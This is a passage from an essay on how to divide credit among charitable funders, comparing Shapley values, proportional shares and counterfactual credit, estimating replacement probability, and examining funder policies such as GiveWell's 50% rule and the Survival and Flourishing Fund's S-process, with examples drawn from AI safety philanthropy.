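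*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) may have the most useful result for funders. It studies projects that need different skills and divides credit in proportion to marginal contributions. When participants can only change their choices one at a time, the result can be worse than the best total by any factor, but the loss has a fixed limit when groups can change their choices together. Alice and Bob could likewise move from 15 to 20 with one conversation.

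Alice and Bob may not get to decide together if Bob has already paid. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose comment Sempere quotes, thinks the Shapley value suits joint decisions in which everyone's choice is still open. If Bob's $1,000 is already in the joint project, Alice can produce 15 units of value by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere, and Ord thinks she should complete it. Sempere replies that this lets Bob manipulate her by committing early to his favorite charity to draw in her money. Ord is clearly right about a single gift that nobody else will react to. Sempere's worry is more serious when the same funders meet every year, and Manheim makes a similar point about large donors, who can rarely assume they are moving last.

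Manheim nevertheless conceded in the discussion of his essay that Shapley values were the wrong tool. He also objected to the usual alternative, writing that telling donors to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to get the correct answer. His objection is reasonable, but a donor who uses Shapley values has to estimate the same responses from other funders, and more of them.

### Merging, effort and luck

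Using the Shapley value only to divide credit for past work avoids most of these problems, but Sempere concedes that the Shapley value has other defects. For example, people can change their credit by merging. At q = 1, if L1 and L2 became one fund, their joint share would rise from 33.3 to 50 at S's expense, without anyone giving more money.

Funders who could replace each other, such as L1 and L2, gain by merging, although Sempere writes that the Shapley value encourages people to split up. Splitting helps funders who can make each part indispensable. If S paid through two foundations and the organization needed both gifts, S's combined share would rise from 66.7 to 83.3.

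Sempere mentions that merging doesn't change the Banzhaf index, which gives equal weight to every group a funder could join. L1 and L2 would get 25 each if counted separately and 50 if merged. But S would get 75 when they were counted separately, so the credits would sum to 125. The practical remedy is to settle the list of players before calculating shares.

The Shapley value also ignores effort. In Sempere's example, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who provides all the money and does all the work. In another version, Pamela makes the call and then splits the money and the work equally with Anna. If the project couldn't have happened without the call, the Shapley value gives the caller half the credit in both versions, and counterfactual credit gives the caller all of it. Someone who introduces a founder to a wealthy donor can therefore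 earn as much credit as the donor. That may be right if introductions are the scarce resource, but it seems wrong as a way of thanking people for what they gave up.

A Shapley value calculated after the fact can also credit a funder for luck. Sempere describes a funder who spends heavily on a project that is almost certain to fail, but somebody unexpectedly saves it. Suppose S paid $100,000 when there was only a 1% chance that any later funder would turn up. If L1 then turns up and nobody could have replaced L1, S's Shapley value is 50. Given what S could have known when making the gift, its expected Shapley value was only 0.5.

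We can use the second figure to evaluate S's judgment, but it requires an estimate of how likely success looked at the time. Seed funders of unpopular organizations and their critics will disagree about that estimate, and neither can check it against the outcome. Sempere also warns that rewarding something other than outcomes may mean rewarding incompetence.

### What the proportional share does well

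The proportional share avoids several of these problems because it uses little information. Anyone with the accounts can check it. Merging L1 and L2 leaves their combined share at 90, and a funder gains nothing by waiting until others have paid. Peter, who made only a phone call, gets no credit. A funder can still buy a larger share by giving more money than the organization can use, but doing so is expensive.

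The lack of information is also its main weakness. S gets 10 whether the $100,000 arrived before the organization opened or in its tenth year. We could partly correct for this by adding interest. At 7% a year, $100,000 grows to about $197,000 in ten years, which raises S's share to 18. That credits S for giving early, but it doesn't reflect that the organization wouldn't have existed without S.

Halstead's case of the $2 action that secures $1 billion came up in an argument about Shapley values, but it is an objection to dividing credit in proportion to contributions. That rule would give the $2 contributor one billionth of the credit. Her Shapley value would be the same as that of any other indispensable contributor, however little she paid.

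Proportional shares are most useful where the dollars are interchangeable. Nobody can fill in a table of groups for thousands of small donors, most of whom never considered what the others would do. A more practical method is to treat them as one player, estimate what their combined money made possible, and divide that player's credit in proportion to what each donor gave. This departs from the rule about who could independently withhold money, so anyone who uses this method should say so.

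### Choosing a rule

Sempere ends his 2020 essay by distinguishing several uses of credit, including choosing what to do together, rewarding people, and dividing credit for a past result. He warns that Shapley values are imperfect for social purposes such as reward. They still seem the best starting point for thanking funders, because they add up to the total value and give some credit to Newton and Leibniz, whose counterfactual credits are zero because each invented calculus independently. Parfit also thought that an act that benefits nobody by itself can be right as part of a set of acts that together benefit people.

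To decide how much to thank each funder, we can keep L2 in the calculation but leave its share unassigned. S and L1 then keep their usual shares, and L2 gets no thanks because it gave no money. Dropping L2 from the calculation would credit L1 as if it had been irreplaceable.

| Use of credit | Rule that serves it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to give next | Counterfactual credit, estimated in advance for each option | A forecast of how other funders will respond |
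| Choosing a plan with other funders | None of the three; compare the total good from each joint plan | Open discussion and broadly shared goals |
| Measuring what all the funders achieved together | Counterfactual credit for the whole group | An estimate of what would have happened without any of them |
| Thanking or rewarding funders for a past result | Shapley value | A list of players settled beforehand, including likely replacements |
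| Judging a funder's foresight | Expected counterfactual credit, based on what the funder could have known | Evidence from the time of the gift |
| Reporting who paid | Proportional share | Accurate accounts |
| Crediting many small donors | Shapley value for the donors as one player, then proportional shares among them | An estimate of what their combined money made possible |

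## Judging whether another funder would have paid

How much credit a funder deserves depends partly on how likely another funder was to pay instead, whether that money would have come as soon and in the same amount, and what good the other funder did with the money it kept. People often play down a gift by saying only that somebody else would have funded the organization anyway, which may be true but is too vague to use in a calculation.

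### Turning the claim into a number

We need four estimates. V is the value of what the organization achieved, and r is the replacement probability, which we called q in the example with S, L1 and L2. d is the fraction of V that would have been lost if the replacement funder had paid, since its money might have come late, in a smaller amount or on worse terms. G is the value of what the replacement funder did with the money it kept.

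In the actual world, the organization produced V and the other funder produced G, so the total is V + G. Now remove the first funder. With probability r, the other funder pays for the organization, which produces (1 − d)V, and G never happens. With probability 1 − r, there is no organization and only G remains. The first funder's counterfactual credit is the difference between the two worlds:

credit = (V + G) − [r(1 − d)V + (1 − r)G] = V[(1 − r) + rd] + rG

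Suppose V = 100, r = 0.6, d = 0.25 and G = 20. The funder gets 40 for the chance that nobody else would have paid, 15 for sparing the organization the delay or worse terms, and 12 for what the other funder could do with the money it kept, for a total of 67.

With these values of V, d and G, the formula simplifies to 100 − 55r. Each increase of 0.1 in r lowers the credit by 5.5, compared with the 10 we found for L1, when we ignored d and G:

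| r | Credit with d = 0.25 and G = 20 | Credit with d = 0 and G = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 83.5 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 50.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 |

Even a funder who was certain to be replaced keeps 45 units of credit. If G were 75, the credit would be 100 for any r, because the other funder's money would have done equal good in either place. So the replacement probability matters most when the other funder had nothing else nearly as good to fund.

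The formula compares the actual world with one in which the donor's money is missing. A donor choosing between gifts also has to subtract what she would have achieved with the same money elsewhere. If that is worth 50, the gift in our example was better than the alternative by 17. If it is worth 70, the gift was slightly worse, and would have been the better choice only if r had been below about 0.55. She should value the alternative in the same way, allowing for the chance that someone else would have paid for that too.

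If several other funders might have paid, r is the chance that at least one would have. If there were three, each with a 30% chance of paying, and they decided independently, r is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If all three would have followed the same adviser, r is only 0.3. AI safety's large donors have often watched the same groups, so treating their decisions as independent would probably overestimate r.

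### Evidence from the time of the gift

The best evidence for r is a written offer from another funder, followed in order by refusals at the time, the date when a second independent funder arrived, and how funders treated similar applicants. People's memories years later are the weakest evidence. Evidence ranks higher if it dates from the decision itself and took some effort or sacrifice to produce.

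A written offer gives an amount and a date, and a funder who makes one has to be ready to pay. We still need to check its conditions. If we take Tallinn's conditional pledge through Lightcone Commons at face value, he would not have paid without the other funders, so the pledge is no evidence that he would have replaced them.

A refusal lowers r, but only for that funder and only around that date. The reason for the refusal also matters. GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012 because it had doubts about the organization, which suggests that GiveWell would not have stepped in for a missing donor. A funder who refuses because somebody else is already paying may be quite willing to step in. A handful of refusals can be enough to judge by in a field with five serious donors, whereas in cancer research many more funders would be left to ask. A lack of refusals may only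 mean that no other funder was asked.

The timing of a second funder's arrival helps to estimate both r and d. If another donor gave unprompted six months after the first, replacement was plausible and the delay would have been short. If nobody else gave for eight years, r was probably low in the early part of that period. A long gap is not conclusive, because the first funder may have met all the organization's needs and left others no reason to give. The second funder must also be independent of the first, which excludes another committee spending the same donor's money and anyone the first funder recruited.

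When there is no direct evidence, we can look at similar applicants. If the likely funders supported three of twenty comparable groups, 0.15 is a reasonable starting point for r. But it is hard to decide which groups are comparable, because early AI safety organizations differed greatly in their founders, reputations and links to universities. There were also never close to twenty of them.

Later recollections are the least reliable evidence because people already know how the organization turned out. A funder that passed over an organization that later succeeded may remember being more interested than it was, and a founder may remember a loyal backer as the only one. Interviews are still worth doing, mainly because they can lead to letters and emails from the time.

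No such records exist for a gift that nobody has made yet, but we can forecast the outcome with and without it. In 2026, FutureSearch, a company with an AI forecasting tool, tried this on 18 AI safety proposals. For each one, the tool estimated the chance of a specific result if a hypothetical donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The forecast for giving nothing allows for other donors stepping in, so it already takes r into account. For ControlAI, a campaign group asking for $1 million, the result was that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the United States would back its statements. Full funding raised the estimated chance of this from 39% to 70%. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which was asking for $171,000, full funding raised the estimated chance of its result from 78% to 81%.

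The small difference for Tarbell does not show that another donor would have paid, because the result may have been likely even if nobody gave the organization more money. A FutureSearch employee wrote up the exercise. The forecasts concern results due by the end of 2028, so we don't know yet how accurate they are.

### Why a later grant is weak evidence

If a large funder starts supporting an organization five years after the seed gift, that does not show it would have paid at the start, because an organization's success changes what funders are willing to do.

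Suppose we start with a 30% estimate that the funder would have paid at the start, and then learn that it gave later. A funder that was willing at the start has a 90% chance of giving later, but an unwilling one might still have a 60% chance, because by then the organization has staff and a track record. The later grant should therefore raise our estimate from 30% to only 39%. Suppose instead that we find a written offer from the time of the seed gift. If a willing funder has a 20% chance of leaving such an offer and an unwilling one has a 1% chance, our estimate should rise from 30% to about 90%. These figures are invented, but the contrast between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on their exact values.

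In academic research, an early grant can greatly increase later funding. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, reports that applicants who scored just below the cutoff for an early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who scored just above it. This was partly because the unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply for other funding.

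A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar result. Successful and unsuccessful candidates did not differ significantly in publications or citations, but the successful ones later received significantly more research income. The researchers weighted the two groups on recorded characteristics to make them comparable, so unrecorded differences could explain part of the gap. A comparison at a cutoff is less prone to that problem. Neither study is about founding an organization. But if an early award can bring in later money by itself, we can't treat the later money as a sign that the award was unnecessary.

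The replacement probability, r, falls further if the seed funder's support created the later funder or persuaded it to care about AI safety, because r describes a world without the seed gift, where that persuasion would not have happened. Suppose the later funder would have paid with probability 0.6 if it cared about AI safety, but had only a one-in-three chance of coming to care without the organization's work. Then r is 0.2, and the credit in our example rises from 67 to 89. The seed funder may also deserve some credit for what the newly persuaded funder gave to other AI safety groups, minus the good that money would have done otherwise.

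This may have happened with Open Philanthropy. A 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, says the Future of Life Institute helped win over Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and had been skeptical about the danger. The article credits the institute only "in part" and offers no evidence. If the claim is right, though, we can't assume that Open Philanthropy would have been ready to replace the institute's first donors.

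### What economists have measured

Economists have studied how donors respond to each other's gifts, mostly in fields with far more donors than AI safety. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) ran a field experiment in which they wrote to 3,000 well-off households in central Florida, asking them to help buy computers for a university's new environmental policy center. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to pay for one $3,000 computer. They told each group that the center already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and promised half of the groups a refund if their appeal fell short.

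| Seed money | Share of households giving | Average gift | Average raised per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $291 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $834 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $1,630 |

More seed money brought in more donors and larger gifts. Between the lowest and highest levels, each extra dollar of seed money attracted about 79 cents in extra gifts, but only the groups that started with $2,000 raised enough to buy their computers.

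Seed money had a similar effect whether or not the letter promised donors a refund if the appeal failed. This counts against the theory that seed money works by reassuring donors that the appeal will reach its goal, since a refund should provide the same reassurance. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore think a promising explanation is that donors treat seed money as a sign of quality. If so, a replacement seed funder with a weaker reputation would have drawn in fewer later donors, and we should include that loss in d.

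These donors were strangers answering a letter, and the largest gift was $250. An AI safety organization's founder could speak to most of the likely donors in person, and one donor could cover the whole budget. I don't expect the 79-cent figure to hold there, but the general tendency to follow an earlier donor plausibly does. The experiment also had no group without seed money, so it did not test what happens when nobody gives first.

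The opposite possibility is *crowding out*, in which funding from one source reduces funding from another. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used tax returns from 8,062 American charities, most of them providing social services, to estimate how government grants affected private gifts between 1985 and 2002. A disaster can increase both grants and gifts, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they relied on outside factors that affect a charity's grants but should not directly affect its donors.

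Andreoni and Payne estimated that a $1,000 grant reduced private gifts by $727. The drop seemed to come from reduced fundraising, not from donors reacting to the grant. Charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which lowered gifts by $772, while the grant's direct effect was to raise gifts by $45. Including the money saved on fundraising, the charities ended up $410 better off. When Andreoni and Payne changed which types of charity they included, reduced fundraising still accounted for at least 70% of the drop in gifts.

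If the same process works in reverse, a charity that lost a $1,000 grant would recover about $727, mostly by asking more people for money, though losses may not mirror gains. The result suggests that replacement depends on the recipient's efforts as well as on other funders' willingness to give. To estimate r, we should find out whether the organization would have kept asking and whether it had anyone left to ask. An AI safety group in 2006 had very few wealthy potential donors, whereas a food bank can write to thousands of households that have never heard from it.

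Using 0.73 as the replacement probability for an early AI safety organization would therefore be a mistake. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) presents British evidence that fits that case better. Andreoni and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, and compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful charities changed. The grants did not fully displace other income and seem to have attracted more of it. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and it lasted well beyond the year of the award.

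The lottery grants typically paid for distinct new activities, as seed money does. Andreoni explains that most charities with continuing programs set a yearly fundraising goal and stop when they reach it, so a grant can easily displace other gifts. A new organization is usually trying to grow, and a first grant may help it raise more. If that was true of the first AI safety groups, going without the seed grant would more likely have reduced their other donations than led other donors to replace it.

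Replacement seems common in medical research. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications made between 1980 and 2000 for standard research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicants, they used the sharp drop in the chance of funding around a cutoff score. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication, an increase of 7%. We would expect this if researchers who narrowly missed a grant usually found other money, so that r was high and d was low.

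However, this result concerns publications, and it could also mean that extra money does little to raise a good laboratory's output. Even if replacement is the right explanation, NIH applicants usually had a university post, other agencies to approach and a chance to reapply. An independent institute with one main backer had far fewer alternatives.

Rejection can also do harm that later funding does not repair. Physics World reported on a study in which unsuccessful NIH applicants were 13% more likely to disappear from the NIH system over the following ten years, although the setback seemed to strengthen some of those who stayed. If a new institute has two researchers and one leaves during a year without funding, a replacement grant the next year may save only part of the institute's value. An estimate of d should include that risk.

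### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 comes closer to a direct test, because it was unrelated to the quality of the fund's grantees and forced other funders to decide which of them to rescue.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received money the fund had promised them, and from those who wanted to set money aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors. It planned to judge these applications by the same standard as any others, while giving some weight to stability. It expected that standard to rise and warned that it might reject a sizable fraction of the applications. Around the same time, it paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, though it kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests.

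Open Philanthropy replaced some of the money, recommending $753,162 to help individual grantees of the fund through career transitions. That figure excludes its grants to affected organizations, which it recorded separately. Five months after the call for applications, a commenter asked how many grants the program had made, but nobody replied in the thread. Calculating a replacement rate would require matching the fund's promised grants with later gifts from every other funder.

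The available evidence suggests that other funders replaced FTX's funding selectively and incompletely. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that FTX's collapse left a sizable funding gap in AI safety and pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by half before recovering half of the loss. Its annual giving nearly doubled over two years to more than $750 million, but that total covers all its causes, and much of the increase may have been unrelated to FTX.

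The career grants also show why we can't simply count former grantees who found new money. A researcher who gets six months' pay to look for another job has a new funder, but her original project may be over. If it is, d in the formula is close to 1.

Even a complete count would probably understate r for a single gift, because the fund's grantees all lost their money at once. Suppose ten good projects each lose $1 million and the only other funder has $4 million to spare. It can replace four of the grants, a replacement rate of 40%. If only one project had lost its grant, the same funder might well have replaced it. To judge one donor's gift, we need the replacement rate for a single loss. The FTX figure would be more useful for judging a donor who supported much of the field at once.

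### Three university centers

University centers had more possible replacement funders than independent institutes did, because academics can apply to charitable trusts and government research councils. Professors also usually keep their salaries when a grant falls through, so V should include only the work that depended on the center's funding.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million, and the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, also supported it. The 2016 article on Silicon Valley donors doesn't mention any other funder offering or refusing to provide the $5.5 million, so the other two funders' support is the best evidence we have on whether someone else would have paid. Leverhulme appears to have been independent of Open Philanthropy,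 but the Future of Life Institute was less so because Open Philanthropy had funded it too.

Their support shows that each was willing to pay for part of the center, but not that either would also have covered Open Philanthropy's part. The $5.5 million was most of the roughly $7.5 million Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by then, and more than half of the $10 million Musk had given the Future of Life Institute for research. The most likely alternative was therefore a smaller center funded by some combination of the institute, Leverhulme and other trusts.

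We can represent this with a large d. If a smaller center would have lost half the value, and the replacement funders' money did 10 units of good elsewhere, Open Philanthropy's credit is 100 − 40r. As r rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the credit falls only from 88 to 72. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that for this grant, asking how large a center others would have funded is more useful than asking whether they would have funded one.

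The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is harder to assess because Tallinn was both a co-founder and a backer. The other founders could have applied to trusts to replace his money, and Cambridge's name would have helped, but the center might not have existed without him. To credit him as a funder, we should imagine him still helping to found the center but giving it nothing. The most useful evidence would be the center's early funding applications and the replies to them.

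Tallinn and Musk later supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but that is weak evidence that either would have replaced its original funders in 2005. The institute's early research covered human enhancement and global catastrophes as well as AI, so a trust with no interest in AI might have funded it. That probably made r higher than for the Singularity Institute in the same years.

Such a trust might also have steered the institute away from AI. If we are dividing credit for the institute's contribution to AI safety, d should include that possibility. In our first example, raising d from 0.25 to 0.6 while keeping r at 0.6 increases the original funder's credit from 67 to 88.

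## How funders' policies toward each other change their credit

Funders can choose how to respond to one another, and some have published rules for doing so. A large funder that fills whatever funding gap remains makes every other donor easy to replace, while one that matches other people's gifts makes those gifts more valuable. Estimating a donor's credit therefore requires knowing the other funders' policies.

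### The giver's dilemma

Suppose a charity has a funding gap of $1 million, and each of two donors would be willing to fill all of it. If either donor learns that the other plans to give, she can keep her money and let the other pay, so both gain by hiding their plans and waiting. Holden Karnofsky called this the "giver's dilemma" in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). His preferred solution was for the donors to be honest with each other and pay $500,000 each. This split matches the Shapley value, which gives each donor half the credit if either could have filled the whole gap.

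The dilemma arises because the donors have different second choices. If they agreed on the next best charity, neither would mind who paid for the first one, because the money saved would go to the same charity either way.

That year, a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI from other donors, and SCI would have raised $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a total of $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added $500,000 to SCI's budget and left other donors with $500,000 to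 give elsewhere.

### Funging, matching and splitting

A foundation can't negotiate with thousands of small donors as it could with another large donor, so it needs a general policy. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three. Under full funging, the foundation waits to see what others give and then fills the rest of the funding gap. Under one-to-one matching, it gives a dollar for every dollar from other donors. Under splitting, it pays a fixed share of the gap whatever the others do.

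Suppose the gap is $10 million, small donors give $4 million, and a foundation that splits pays half the gap:

| Policy | Foundation gives | Charity receives | What a small donor's extra $1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full funging | $6 million | $10 million | $0 |
| One-to-one matching | $4 million | $8 million | $2 |
| Splitting | $5 million | $9 million | $1 |

The last column shows changes to the charity's budget. To convert these into credit, let g be the good that a foundation dollar does elsewhere, as a fraction of the good it would do at this charity. The small donor's credit for an extra dollar is g under funging, 2 − g under matching and 1 under splitting. If g is 0.5, the three credits are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. If g is 1, they are all 1, so the policy makes no difference to credit.

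Donors may disagree about g. Open Philanthropy also funds farm animal welfare, and a donor who cares only about AI safety may see no value in money that moves from an AI group to animal welfare. If so, g is zero for her, and she achieves nothing by giving to an organization that Open Philanthropy would fully fund anyway.

### The 50% rule and its critics

In 2015, GiveWell used splitting to decide how much Good Ventures should give to its recommended charities. It added up the funding gaps it considered essential to fill, which came to $24.9 million, and then a wider set of gaps that it thought would also appeal to individual donors. Good Ventures would pay all of the first total or half of the second, whichever was larger. Half of the second was larger, at about $44.4 million, so the second total must have been close to $89 million.

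GiveWell was willing to fill the essential gaps completely because it cared more about those than about other donors' incentives. But if Good Ventures had paid for everything, GiveWell would have stopped recommending these charities to individuals, whom it expected to give tens of millions of dollars that year and possibly much more later. It set Good Ventures' share at 50% largely to avoid basing it on a forecast of individual giving. A share based on a forecast would have brought back funging, because Good Ventures would have paid less whenever GiveWell expected individuals to pay more.

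GiveWell dropped the rule in 2016. Good Ventures moved to a budget it set with Open Philanthropy, based on its total giving and priorities rather than the size of the charities' funding gaps. Under a fixed budget, a small donor's gift doesn't change how much Good Ventures gives in total, but it could still change which charities get the money.

Karnofsky had discussed the options with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali had not come across splitting before but thought it was defensible. Splitting lets the large funder move first and set a clear target for everyone else, without talking to each donor. He expected full funging to deter donors eventually, though they might take a couple of years to realize that their gifts made no difference. Matching seemed a poor fit because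 it would make Good Ventures' giving depend on other people's choices. Economists also hadn't settled whether donors respond to a match by cutting their own gifts, which would undo its advantage. Ali knew of no research on GiveWell's exact problem, so he was offering an informed opinion about an untested policy.

The notes also describe a compromise, in which Good Ventures would pay half the gap, wait for other donors, and then pay half of whatever remained. In our example, it would pay $5 million and later another $500,000, and a small donor's extra dollar would add 50 cents to the charity's total. Alternatively, Good Ventures could top up each charity to 80% of its gap. An extra dollar would then add a full dollar if other donors were going to take the charity past 80% anyway, and nothing if they weren't.

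In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman objected that an equal split was far from fair. Good Ventures planned to give away around ten billion dollars, and he thought its share would probably exceed 80% if shares were based on size. He also thought splitting misled donors, who would see a large foundation leave half of a funding gap open and assume that money was scarce.

Karnofsky replied that a fair share should reflect what individuals could give in the long run. He expected their giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures filled every funding gap. He considered 50% a plausible long-run share.

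An 80% share would not have changed what a small donor's dollar added while the gap stayed open, but it would have left room for fewer such dollars. In our example, Good Ventures would pay $8 million, and small donors with $4 million to give would need only half of that to fill the rest of the gap. The disagreement therefore depends on what they would do with the other $2 million. Karnofsky thought full funding would have put Good Ventures' own money to slightly better use but other donors' money to worse use, and he guessed that the second effect was larger. That is plausible for people who give because of a specific recommendation, but someone who trusts GiveWell's research in general might have given to its next suggestion.

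### When an unfilled gap carries over

Under splitting, a donor's dollar adds a full dollar to a charity's funds only if this year's unmet needs don't affect next year's grants. Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out that they often do. Suppose a small donor gives $100 to a charity whose unmet needs all carry over. Next year's gap is $100 smaller, so a foundation that pays half of it gives $50 less. The following year's gap is $50 smaller, so the foundation gives $25 less, and the year after that it gives $12.50 less. After three years, the foundation has cut its giving by $87.50, and the donor's $100 has added only $12.50 to the charity's funds.

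Many needs don't wait that long, because a researcher takes another job or a deadline passes. If a fraction x of unmet needs lapses each year, then $100 from a small donor meets $100x of needs that would have lapsed in the first year. The foundation would have met half of the remaining needs the next year, and the other half would again have been at risk of lapsing. Adding up all the years gives:

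needs met that would otherwise have lapsed = $100 × 2x ÷ (1 + x)

This comes to about $18 if 10% of needs lapse each year, $40 if 25% do, and $67 if 50% do. A foundation could avoid most of this funging by funding half of each year's new needs and ignoring old ones, as Shulman suggested.

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2014 that a gift might lower Good Ventures' grant the next year, but he considered the link indirect and rough. Shulman's calculation shows the link can be strong if a foundation applies the same formula every year. GiveWell used the 50% rule only once, so these effects had little time to build up.

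A gift to a very young organization can increase, rather than reduce, what other funders give later. More money in the first year probably makes the organization larger and its next funding gap wider, so a foundation that pays half of that gap gives more. A reader raised this possibility, and Shulman agreed. It is one reason to expect less funging of seed money than of later gifts.

### Open Philanthropy's limit on its share of a budget

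The 50% rule applied only to GiveWell's recommended charities. *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (Muehlhauser, 2017) described a different practice for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, so that the organization wouldn't depend too heavily on one source. Sometimes it filled the funding gap only until its own grant equaled all other donations combined.

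We can see how that works for an organization that needs $2 million:

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Organization receives | What another donor's extra $1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $2 |
| $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million | $2 |
| $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million | $0 |

Each dollar from other donors releases one of Open Philanthropy's until their total reaches $1 million, and replaces one after that. So donors who expect the organization to miss its target have a reason to give early and draw in a larger grant, while donors who expect it to reach the target have a reason to wait. Muehlhauser listed both problems among Open Philanthropy's unresolved questions.

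The limit also affects the replacement probability. In the first two rows, if a smaller donor had dropped out, Open Philanthropy would have given less instead of replacing the gift, even though it had billions of dollars. The smaller donors therefore deserve credit for leverage as well as for their own gifts.

However, Open Philanthropy's limit was a preference, not a binding rule, and it might have made an exception for an organization in trouble. We need evidence that it set a particular grant with the limit in mind, as it did when it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget in 2017. A partial grant also doesn't show that the organization had little room for more funding. Melanie Basnak, a grantmaker at a funder that often caps its share on purpose, says the funder supports only organizations it considers worth funding at their full projected budgets.

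### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn helped design the S-process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) method for choosing grants. The fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that a standard round has six recommenders and that the funders make the final decisions. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. A computer program then gives the recommenders imaginary budgets, sized by how much the funders trust each of them. The recommenders take turns spending small amounts on whatever they value most, given what the others have already funded.

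Taking turns can solve the giver's dilemma. Suppose two recommenders have $1 million each and both rank the same $1 million project first. If they take turns, each pays half and keeps $500,000 for their second choice. But if one pretends to prefer her second choice, the other pays for the whole project. A recommender in one round thought there were plenty of opportunities for this strategy, but that his colleagues had done their best not to use them.

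The S-Process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that twelve recommenders in three groups helped distribute $19.86 million of Tallinn's money. The $54,000 recommended for MIRI came entirely from one group of three recommenders. The group of six recommended nothing for it, and neither did a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. With a different group of three, MIRI might have received no recommendation.

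The fund also pays some applicants early through Speculation Grants, which it deducts from the final recommendation. It had awarded the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $1.12 million this way when the round recommended $1.62 million, so the early grant brought money forward without raising the total. It had awarded a laboratory at the Australian National University $480,000, but the round recommended only $32,000, so that early grant seems to have added $448,000.

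Since 2025, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have been able to ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which one of the round's funders pays as outside donations arrive. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes how the program accounts for those donations. The program divides the estimated value of the fund's money and the outside donations together by the estimated value of the fund's money alone, and gives more weight to applicants with a higher ratio. If a $100,000 pledge attracts $100,000 from other donors and every dollar is equally useful, the ratio is 2.

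This probably overstates the pledge's leverage. Outside gifts count even if the donor had already promised them or had never heard of the pledge. If $70,000 of the $100,000 would have come anyway, the pledge brought in only $30,000, and the correct figure is 1.3.

Outside donors can overstate their leverage too. Suppose the organization raises $150,000 and claims the whole pledge. Without one donor's $20,000, it would still have raised $130,000 and claimed the whole pledge, so her gift released none of the pledged money.

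Gifts from the round's own funders, or from organizations they fund, don't qualify for matching. Moskovitz helped fund the main round in 2026, so on a literal reading of this rule, Coefficient Giving's grants would not qualify for that round's matching pledges.

### Dividing credit between donors and advisers

When one person provides the money and another chooses the grants, both can deserve credit for the result. Suppose a donor gives $1 million, and her adviser finds grants worth 100 units of good. Without the adviser, she would have chosen grants worth 60. Without her money, the adviser would have achieved nothing. The donor's counterfactual credit is 100 and the adviser's is 40, while their Shapley values are 80 and 20. If the donor would have given nothing without the adviser, each would have a Shapley value of 50.

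The adviser may be replaceable too. If an adviser finds grants worth 100 and another would have found grants worth 90, the first adviser's counterfactual credit is 10. Tallinn could have invited someone else in place of any recommender, so a recommender's credit comes from choosing differently than the likely substitute would have.

A modest improvement can be valuable when an adviser influences a lot of money. For example, raising the value of $20 million in gifts from 60 to 100 units per million adds 800 units. If the advice costs $500,000, spending that sum on the better grants instead would have added only 50 units. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* finds that research for funders can sometimes do more good per dollar than highly effective programs, even if its influence lasts a year or less.

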